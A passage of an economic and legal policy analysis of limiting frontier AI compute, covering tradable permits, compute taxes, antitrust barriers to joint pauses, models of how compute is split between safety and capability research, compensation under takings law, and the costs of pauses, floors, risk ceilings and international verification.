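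Trading permits saves money because the developers value compute differently. After an equal cut, the last unit given up costs the largest developer $50 million and the middle one $90 million. Both gain if the largest sells the middle one a permit at any price in between. They stop trading after ten permits, when another unit is worth $60 million to each of them. The smallest developer also values its next unit at $60 million, so it has no reason to trade. Trading reduces the total loss by $200 million, or 7%, and would reduce it further if the developers' valuations differed more.

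How the government hands out the permits determines who bears the loss but doesn't change the total. If each developer gets 30 permits, the smallest sells 20 for $1.2 billion and ends up $900 million better off. The largest has to buy ten, and its loss doubles.

A race makes trade less attractive. The largest developer starts with 40 units more than its closest rival and ends level with it. It might refuse to sell at $60 million a permit, because selling would also shrink its lead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends on the most capable firm. If they are right, trade can also defeat the purpose of the limit, because a rich developer could buy all 90 permits and carry on almost as before. The government could prevent this by also setting a maximum for each developer.

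### Taxes or quantity limits

A tax of $60 million per unit would produce the same cut as 90 tradable permits, because each developer would give up every unit it valued at less than $60 million. Developers would pay $5.4 billion in tax on the 90 units they kept, on top of their $2.7 billion loss. The tax is a transfer to the government, so only the $2.7 billion is a cost to society.

The two policies differ when the government misjudges the developers' costs. If cutting compute turns out to be twice as expensive as expected, developers give up only 45 units under the tax and lose $1.35 billion. Under permits, they still give up 90 units and lose $5.4 billion. A tax limits how expensive the last unit given up can be but leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while permits do the opposite.

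The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with quantity limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A limit is better if harm rises more steeply with each extra unit than the cost of cutting does, and a tax is better if the cost rises more steeply. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain level of compute, a tax set slightly too low could be disastrous, which favours a limit. If danger builds up gradually, a tax avoids forcing developers into very expensive cuts. Nobody knows well how steeply either the harm or the cost rises. Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute in 2026 instead of cutting its research, so a modest tax might have changed its plans very little.

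A compute tax could also reduce safety work. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. If both amounts change by a factor *c*, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

*c*^(α − θβ)

In the model, α measures how strongly safety responds to compute, and β measures how strongly performance does. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises, which determines the size of the "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. If α and β are both 0.5, halving all compute raises the odds of avoiding disaster by 41% when θ is 2, but lowers them by 16% when θ is 0.5.

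They find that among identical developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by computer for many sets of inputs but did not prove it or estimate θ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limits on resources can backfire, particularly when there are few firms, because companies with more resources can do more safety work. Exempting safety research from the tax or limit would reduce the problem, but the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research.

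### Market power and entrenchment

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. Free permits could do this, because the government would give them to companies already in the market. In the example, the 90 permits are worth $5.4 billion at $60 million each. A newcomer would have to buy its permits from its competitors, who could refuse to sell.

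Compute floors can shut out newcomers too. If companies must use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, a start-up without customers can do hardly any research. The government could exempt small developers, but some would then stay just small enough to qualify. But the AI Futures Project points out that a percentage rule applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes.

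The race models suggest that having fewer developers could make AI safer. In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold if developers value better performance for its own sake, as a company with paying customers would. Neither model includes the higher prices that customers might pay with fewer suppliers.

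### Why antitrust law can block an agreement

Developers could try to avoid the cost of cutting alone by agreeing to slow down together, but US law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider its justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause is this kind of agreement, because competitors agree not to develop or release products.

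The risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and order pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. According to Felstead, the central difficulty is that the commitments, monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

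A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a developer would have to risk years of litigation to find out. If it lost, it could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

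Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Gan points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, but he doesn't claim that it would cover a pact to slow research. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. The accord sets no limit on speed, but Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

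Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. A developer that obeys a legal order to stop is not conspiring with its competitors. A statute would matter even more for quotas or tradable permits, because competitors who divided research compute by private agreement would look much like a cartel dividing production. If Congress set the total and a regulator issued the permits, developers would not have to negotiate each other's limits.

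## Whether customers, research, investors, suppliers or taxpayers pay

Supporters of pacing usually want developers to do more safety research and less capability research, and both kinds need chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from the researchers who build more capable models. He measures the cost in lost services, but who loses money depends on contracts, loans and possibly the US Constitution.

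### Three uses of compute, a budget and a deadline

In Gan's model, one developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At full speed its takeoff lasts 18 months, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator can move more compute into safety research, and looks for the split with the lowest probability of catastrophe that meets two constraints. The first is a service budget, which limits how much service customers may lose, including what they lose by getting better models late. Gan mostly sets it at 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. The second is a deadline that represents a rival catching up, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

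To calculate delays, Gan uses a "research clock", which counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. Capacity grows with the square root of research compute, so at a constant research share it doubles every 12 months. By month *t* the full-speed developer has accumulated an amount proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18, when it finishes. A developer that halves its research share accumulates capacity at 1/√2, or 0.71, times that rate, and finishes when:

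0.71 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives *t* = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the work would take 18 × √2, or 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels.

The square root is a fairly mild assumption. It implies that halving compute initially slows research by a factor of 1.4, whereas the slowdown formula discussed earlier gave about 1.7 for a lasting cut.

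### Why 63.5% is the dividing line

Suppose the regulator has already used up the service budget by taking compute from customers. Research still has 50% of the compute, customers have 35.2% and safety has 14.8%. Another percentage point for safety could come from either research or customers.

If the compute comes from customers, they lose some service until takeoff ends, but no model arrives late. If it comes from research, takeoff ends 0.11 months (about three days) later. Customers then keep their compute but get each better model slightly late. They also wait longer for the end of takeoff, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other work. Customers lose a lot from that wait if they can use all of those chips, which would raise their share of compute to 95%. They lose much less if the chips suit only training and their share returns to 45%.

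Taking the point from research also reduces danger more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers get extra time before each new level of capability arrives. The world also spends longer exposed to each level, but with Gan's inputs, what researchers learn in the extra time outweighs the added exposure, and the cumulative hazard falls by 25% more.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Services lost (index units) | Fall in hazard per unit of services lost |
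|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers get 95% of compute after takeoff | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers get 45% | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Research is a cheaper source of compute than customers, for the same reduction in hazard, only if customers will have less than about 63.5% of compute after takeoff. A point from research reduces hazard 1.25 times as much as a point from customers, so it is worth taking if it costs less than 1.25 × 0.39, or 0.49 units. The late arrival of better models costs 0.30 units, which leaves 0.19 for the late finish. The late finish costs that much if the value of customers' services would jump by 34% at the end of takeoff. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute, so a 34% jump takes 1.8 times as much compute, and 1.8 times 35.2% is about 63.5%.

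### What moves the line

| Assumption changed | Dividing line | Cheaper source if customers get 95% after takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Customers |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116.0% | Research |
| Research starts with 65% of compute, instead of 50% | 97.4% | Research |
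| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, instead of 11.5% | 106.5% | Research |
| Value of services grows with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Research |

A line above 100% means that cutting research compute does less harm than cutting customers' compute, however much compute customers can use. The larger service budget has this effect because customers have little compute left by the time it runs out, so losing each further point hurts them more. A large research share has the same effect because one point is then a small part of the research effort, so losing it causes less delay.

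The last row may matter most. Gan's square root implies that customers buy about 2% more when the price falls by 1%. He cites short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues (2025) that put the increase just above 1% for language models. At that level, the value of extra compute to customers falls quickly, so a cut hurts them far more than the square root suggests. Taking the compute from research would then sacrifice far less value. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, which would weaken this result.

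Anthropic's accounts also suggest, though less clearly, that the cuts should come from research. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. In Gan's calculations, cutting research is cheaper in all cases once its share exceeds 64%. But the 73% includes free users, who could account for 7 points by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and safety work, which took about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026 by Anthropic's own rough count. Subtracting both leaves about 62%, slightly below the 64% threshold, and subtracting staff use of Claude for ordinary office work would lower it further.

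Gan also argues that Anthropic reserves chips for research, even while customers wait, partly to stay ahead of rivals, and that this benefits Anthropic more than the public. By this argument, a regulator who also considered the danger would reduce research before rationing customers further.

### From 75% to 51%

At full speed, the developer in Gan's scenario has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Diverting compute from customers so that safety gets a constant 14.8% of the total lowers this to 58%. Concentrating the diversion early, with the same total loss of service to customers, lowers it to 51%. Under that plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety work reduces risk throughout later development, and customers lose less service when compute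 is diverted early because the developer's models are weaker and it has fewer chips.

At this budget, timing matters much more than who bears the loss. Letting the regulator also cut research lowers the probability under the best plan by less than one percentage point. Who bears the loss matters more when customers are allowed to lose more. With a budget of 69.1%, a plan that takes only from customers lowers the probability to 30%, while one that also cuts research lowers it to 21%, even if customers can use all the freed chips.

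These probabilities follow from assumed inputs. The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project, which also judges that careful regulation could lower it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%, and the dividing line stays at 63.5%. He also tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. Committing to a fixed split before knowing which version is true makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety research also makes models more capable.

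The model has no prices, so it can't show who loses money. When customers "pay" in it, they get less service. It also has only one developer, so customers can't switch to a rival. Gan assumes a regulator can see how the developer divides its compute and enforce the split.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety was voluntary. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a Superalignment team to lead the work and expected other teams to contribute.

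OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the compute. According to Quartz's summary of this reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Tech Brew reports that a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle the matter, and compute used by other teams for the same purpose might count towards the pledge.

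Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, it could have provided very little compute. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023. Suppose this compute provided 100 units a year, and OpenAI's total supply then doubled every year.

| Year | Share of all compute if the pledge means 20 units a year | Share if it means 5 units a year |
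|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A team with a 1% to 2% share in the first year would have fallen short of the promise on either reading, but by the fourth year the same share would have met the weaker one. Outsiders can check a pledge only if it states the total it applies to, the period, the type of chip and what counts as safety research. Anthropic's 6% estimate doesn't meet that standard either, because it relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

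### Who pays when a law forbids the planned use

If a law stops a developer from using chips it has already ordered, the developer probably still has to pay for them. Anthropic has few ways out of its take-or-pay contracts. It can end its Amazon contract, worth at least $110 billion through April 2036, only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its Microsoft contract has a similar condition, and its leases of Broadcom equipment end early only after a default, as CNA reports. None of these conditions covers a change in the law, although the contracts may contain other clauses that Anthropic hasn't made public.

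US contract law can excuse a party when a new law makes its promise illegal or impracticable, or destroys the main purpose both sides had in mind. Neither rule would help Anthropic much if a law limited its research, because paying Amazon would still be legal and the chips could still serve customers. A promise to pay regardless of use also suggests that Anthropic accepted the risk of not needing the capacity. Leases that finance equipment are often stricter, with "hell or high water" clauses that require the lessee to pay whatever happens. Anthropic would have a better case if the law shut down all use of its models.

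The loss could move to the supplier if the law instead barred cloud companies from providing any frontier developer with more than a fixed amount of compute. Amazon could not legally deliver compute above that limit, so Anthropic would probably not owe money for it, and Amazon would have to find other tenants. The two laws could reduce research by the same amount but leave different companies with billions of dollars in losses.

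If Amazon's minimum applies to the whole contract rather than to each year, Anthropic could use less during a one-year limit and catch up afterwards. Because of the 90-day exit mentioned earlier, xAI would bear much of the loss on its deals with Anthropic, which are worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029.

### Shareholders, chipmakers and lenders

As long as a developer can pay its bills, its shareholders bear the loss. Amazon, which is also a supplier, may own at most 12% of Anthropic, according to Mint. If Anthropic pays it $1 billion for idle chips, Amazon loses up to $120 million through its shares but still collects the $1 billion. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. A limit that delayed new capacity could therefore delay the loans just as Anthropic's revenue growth slowed.

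Chipmakers keep the money from past sales but lose future orders, which is why they lose so much value in McCluskey's model of a two-year pause. AMD could lose both as a supplier and as an investor, because it has agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity worth more than $20 billion and to buy up to $5 billion of its shares. Smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda may be more exposed, because they don't have other businesses to fall back on as Amazon does. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips from the two companies, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Zvi quotes.

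Lenders lose money only if the developer stops paying and the chips sell for less than the remaining debt. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion from lenders, then leases them to a developer. The developer defaults after two years, when the company still owes $6 billion. If the chips lose 28% of their value a year, they are then worth $5.2 billion. The shareholders lose their whole stake and the lenders lose $0.8 billion. If an industry-wide limit also halves the price of used chips, the lenders recover $2.6 billion and lose $3.4 billion.

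A guarantee moves that loss to whoever gave it. Broadcom has promised to cover part of any shortfall on one of Anthropic's leases, so the chipmaker, rather than a lender, could bear much of the loss.

Households could pay through their electricity bills. Utilities build power lines and other equipment for new data centres and recover the cost over many years, so other customers may have to cover it if a data centre uses less power than planned. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

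Taxpayers share the loss even without a compensation scheme. A company can normally deduct rent on idle chips from its taxable profit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the government loses up to 21 cents for each dollar of that rent, once the company has enough profit to tax.

### When the Constitution might require compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have long held that a regulation can go far enough to count as a taking, but companies rarely win such cases. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), judges weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

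An order to stop training would probably not require compensation under that test. The chips would keep much of their value because developers could use them for other work. Frontier developers would also find it hard to claim they were surprised, since several of them had publicly called for regulation before signing some of their largest contracts. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, which suggests that a temporary pause on training wouldn't automatically be one either.

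In a closer parallel, the US government ordered gold mines to close in 1942 so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential mines, and the owners sued for their losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A judge could apply the same reasoning to data centres that had to stop training, although the Court also relied heavily on wartime needs.

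Suppliers who lost business would have an even weaker claim. *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) concerned a company with a contract to buy steel. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output, which made the contract worthless. The Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

The developer would have a much stronger claim to compensation if the government took the chips for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation when a federal programme made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. An order to give government researchers a fifth of a data centre might count as the same kind of appropriation, but a rule requiring the developer to use that fifth for its own safety research looks more like ordinary regulation.

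Destroying a dangerous model would raise a different problem, because the developer would lose the whole asset. But in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without compensating them for the trees' value. A government that could show a model was dangerous would rely on that decision.

### Whether to pay anyway

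Congress could compensate developers even if the Constitution doesn't require it. The usual argument for doing so is that it would be unfair for a few companies and their lenders to bear the whole cost of lowering the risk of catastrophe when everyone benefits. Having to pay for the limits it imposes might also discourage the government from imposing ones that achieve little, and compensation would give developers less reason to fight the law.

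The fairness argument is weaker when the companies created the danger. Governments don't usually pay factories to stop polluting, and investors in frontier AI have accepted political risk in return for the chance of very high profits.

Compensation can also encourage investors to build too much. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would be worth $13 billion without a limit on training, but only $4 billion with one. If there is a 50% chance of a limit, the data centre is worth $8.5 billion on average, so nobody should build it. But if the government promises to cover the full loss, the investor is sure of $13 billion and builds it anyway. The investor gains $3 billion, taxpayers pay an average of $4.5 billion, and society is on average $1.5 billion worse off. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro made this argument about land in 1984.

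The cost of compensation depends heavily on which losses it covers. At third-quarter prices, covering the rent on half of Anthropic's research compute for a year would cost about $13 billion, if research still took two-thirds of its spending. Compensating the company for a one-year delay to all its profits would cost about $161 billion, by the estimate given earlier. Courts that find a taking normally award the property's market value, not the owner's lost profits, so the smaller figure is the more realistic starting point.

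A narrower scheme could avoid some of the waste. The government could cover only contracts signed before it announced the limit, so that developers couldn't order more chips at public expense. It could also subtract what the chips earn elsewhere from its payments, though a developer compensated for all its lost income would have no reason to look for customers. Paying a fixed share of the rent would preserve that incentive. Or the government could rent the idle capacity itself and lend it to safety researchers. Taxpayers would then fund the extra safety compute that in Gan's model comes from customers or research.

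## How cost estimates shape the rules

Two rules that slow research by the same amount can cost a developer very different sums, depending on what the developer may do with its chips and when the delay comes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for US regulation, which it spent about a week on and calls tentative. It would start with a pause, which is the simplest to enforce, then move to either compute floors or a ban on research with the newest models, and finally to a ceiling on risk.

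### A pause with every chip serving customers

The pause would stop all work on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring developers to use their compute only for external inference and to leave idle any chips they don't need to meet customer demand.

Outside users had at most 34% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so this rule would have almost tripled the capacity available to them. With an elasticity of demand of 2, as in the earlier example, prices would fall by 42% and revenue would rise by 72%. Even if revenue didn't rise, Anthropic would keep earning from its existing models, and its main loss would come from releasing the next one late. The rule would also stop any safety research that needs chips, and Anthropic's staff could no longer use Claude for their own work.

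A developer that saw a pause coming could generate training data beforehand and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run models during the pause. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

### Floors for customers and safety research

The second option lets some research continue. Developers might have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

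| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | Estimated actual spending | Spending under both floors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside users | At most $3.02 billion | $6.26 billion |
| Safety research | About $0.36 billion | $2.24 billion |
| Capability research and internal use | About $5.57 billion | $0.45 billion |

The actual safety figure is very rough because it applies Anthropic's count for one week to the whole half-year. But the floors would clearly leave little for capability research, which would lose about 92% of its budget. The safety compute would bring in no revenue, and rivals could read the results for free.

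The AI Futures Project wants publication mainly because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that has to publish everything it runs on its safety compute has little reason to hide capability research there, because it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. However, the company may keep its best code out of safety experiments to protect it, which would make the findings less relevant to its real models. The project would start with a floor of about 5% and some exceptions for sensitive code, then raise the floor once the system worked.

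The customer floor has loopholes too. An outside firm could buy inference, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. A developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The project would ban both.

A percentage rule also lets research grow with the company. Gan notes that a developer limited to a share of its compute could regain speed by buying more. Under a strict floor that leaves 5% for capability research, Anthropic would have to spend $111 billion on compute in half a year to get back to $5.57 billion of that research. Ordinary growth could restore the lost research within months under a mild floor.

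### Research with older models

Under the third option, developers could use a model to do or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. No chips would stand idle, and customers could use a new model months before the developer's own researchers could. The developer would keep all its current revenue and lose only the help the new model would have given to research. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a milder version.

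How much the rule slows research depends on how much AI speeds it up, which experts dispute. The slowdown is small if newer models help only a little, but if they help a lot, the rule slows research most when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt AI will accelerate its own development will accept the rule, since they would expect only a small slowdown.

Researchers could get around the rule by using the newest model and describing the work as ordinary programming. Auditors would have to look at what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work would reduce the cost but make mislabelling easier. The rule would also have to specify whether further training of an old model restarts the nine months.

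### A ceiling on assessed risk

The fourth option limits danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require the estimate to stay below 1% a month. A developer with strong evidence that its models were safe could continue at full speed. Others might have to slow down, use safer but less efficient methods, or withdraw a model that was already earning revenue.

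The 1% figure comes from an example in which regulation lowers the total risk during takeoff from 75% to 40%. Three companies that each carry a 1% risk a month would reach a total of 40% in about 17 months. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

Nobody can measure this risk directly, so a developer can best game the rule by persuading the assessors that its models are safe. The developer might also neglect safety research that takes several years to produce results, because the assessments reward low near-term risk.

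Developers would find it very hard to predict how long a ceiling would delay them. The ceiling in Gan's scenario causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A floor, by contrast, causes the same delay however productive safety research is, but leaves the level of risk uncertain. A company about to sign a ten-year contract for chips could plan for a floor much more easily than for a ceiling.

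### When the delay falls

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. The table shows the dates that Gan's equations give if each rule starts at the Automated Coder. The dates for the floors use the project's assumption that published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

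| Rule | Halfway point of takeoff | End of takeoff | Time spent in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 15.1 | Month 18.0 | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | Month 21.1 | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | Month 24.5 | Month 28.2 | 3.7 months |
| Only models at least nine months old | Month 19.6 | Month 25.6 | 6.0 months |

The floors delay the end of takeoff by ten months, but more than nine of those come in the first half. The rule on older models causes a shorter overall delay but doubles the length of the second half. A risk ceiling delays progress later still. Gan's has no effect until month 13, when the full-speed developer would first exceed it. Late delays cost a developer less at first, but they come when its models are most valuable and each month of delay probably loses it the most revenue.

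Late delays can also be more dangerous if a foreign rival doesn't slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when only the leading country limits its developers.

| Rule in the leading country | If danger ends when either country completes takeoff | If each country remains dangerous until it completes its own |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
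| 12-month pause, research compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the first column, the two rules that delay progress late make a catastrophe more likely than it would be with no limit. They lower the risk from the leading country's own models, but the rival catches up just as both countries reach dangerous levels of capability. In the second column, no rule in one country seems to achieve much if the rival stays dangerous after the leader has finished. These percentages depend on Gan's illustrative inputs.

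Without a rival, the ranking depends on how safety research works. Gan tried ten sets of assumptions, and floors lowered the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points in every case. The ceiling's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Late delay did well when safety research became more productive as models improved, which is what the AI Futures Project expects. A government unsure how safety research works has good reason to prefer floors, even though a well-run ceiling could do better.

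### Caps on training operations

An absolute cap forbids any training run above a fixed number of operations, regardless of the company's size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" of this kind and cites 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical ceiling in regulatory proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a stricter draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, set a lower limit for further training of existing models, and require countries to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips.

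The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation.

| Cap | Cost of a run at the cap | H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $225 million | 52,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | 5,200 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.2 million | 520 |

Most universities and start-ups have little to report under a threshold, because their training runs stay below it. MIRI's cap would probably prevent a frontier developer from training any successor to its current models. The developer could keep selling those models, but its training runs couldn't grow with its business, as they could under a percentage floor.

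The threshold for monitoring matters as much as the cap. Sixteen H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI's draft can safely exempt smaller clusters from monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 46 days, so a regulator that monitored only clusters above that threshold could miss a forbidden training run.

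Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP run three years later with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, for less than $1 million. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, and lower it when a model reaches a given benchmark score with less compute than before. Each reduction would bring more small developers under the rule. A cap that at first restricts a few rich companies could therefore eventually restrict hundreds of laboratories, which would make it more expensive to enforce.

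A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its *AI 2040* plan doubts that limits on large data centres would be enough, because researchers might discover an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. The commenter would restrict the publication of AI research. The reply was that this could make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Scientists outside the frontier companies would also lose access to one another's work, a loss that wouldn't appear in any developer's accounts.

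### What verification adds

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies should be enough for rules within one country. Fifty auditors at $500,000 a year each would cost $25 million a year. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the auditors' pay would hardly matter. Developers would probably worry more about leaks, since auditors would see model designs and perhaps customers' data. Developers would also have to record what each chip was doing, which could take a lot of work at a company like Anthropic that runs everything on one shared pool of chips.

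An agreement between the United States and China needs more than auditors, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can. In the AI Futures Project's plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Al Ramiah and colleagues add hardware checks, such as making chips stop after a set number of operations or require a renewed licence to keep working. They accept that some of this hardware still needs development.

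Without preparation, an international pause could be far more expensive. The AI Futures Project warns that each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its chips because the other couldn't tell how they were being used. If Anthropic had to switch off 80% of its compute, the remaining 20% could handle only about 59% of its usual work for outside users, even if it stopped all research, based on how it divided its compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so a proportional fall in revenue would cost it more than $500 million a week. It would lose less if it served its best-paying customers first.

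Equipment that restricts a data centre to inference could avoid most of this loss, but companies would have to install it before the pause. If the equipment cost Anthropic $1 billion, it would pay for itself by averting a shutdown of about two weeks. If no pause ever came, most of the money would be wasted.

The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement can last. In Gan's model, two countries agree to a pause, and each could secretly resume research. *C* is what a country gains by cooperating, *R* is what it gets in an open race, and *T* is what it gets if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time. The other country has *w* months to respond. Monitoring is measured by the average number of times a month it would detect cheating, and η is the cost of each unit:

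monitoring needed = ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ *w*

monitoring a country will pay for = (*C* − *R*) ÷ η

With Gan's values (*C* = 2.5, *R* = 1, *T* = 3.2 and η = 27), a 12-month response time requires monitoring of 0.032, and each country would pay for up to 0.056. This gives only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught ends up in an open race.

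Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later would catch up sooner. The response time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, which makes monitoring more expensive. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Countries with equal capabilities would have less time. Gan has no evidence for several of these values, so the dates are only examples. But the AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, which could have the same problem.

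### What happens to stored-up compute when a limit ends

A developer that pauses while its data centres keep growing can resume with far more chips. In Gan's scenario, the developer has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause. That is why the pause in the earlier table delays the end of takeoff by only five months and makes the second half of takeoff faster than it would have been without any limit. For the same reason, a developer's revenue from later models arrives less than a year late.

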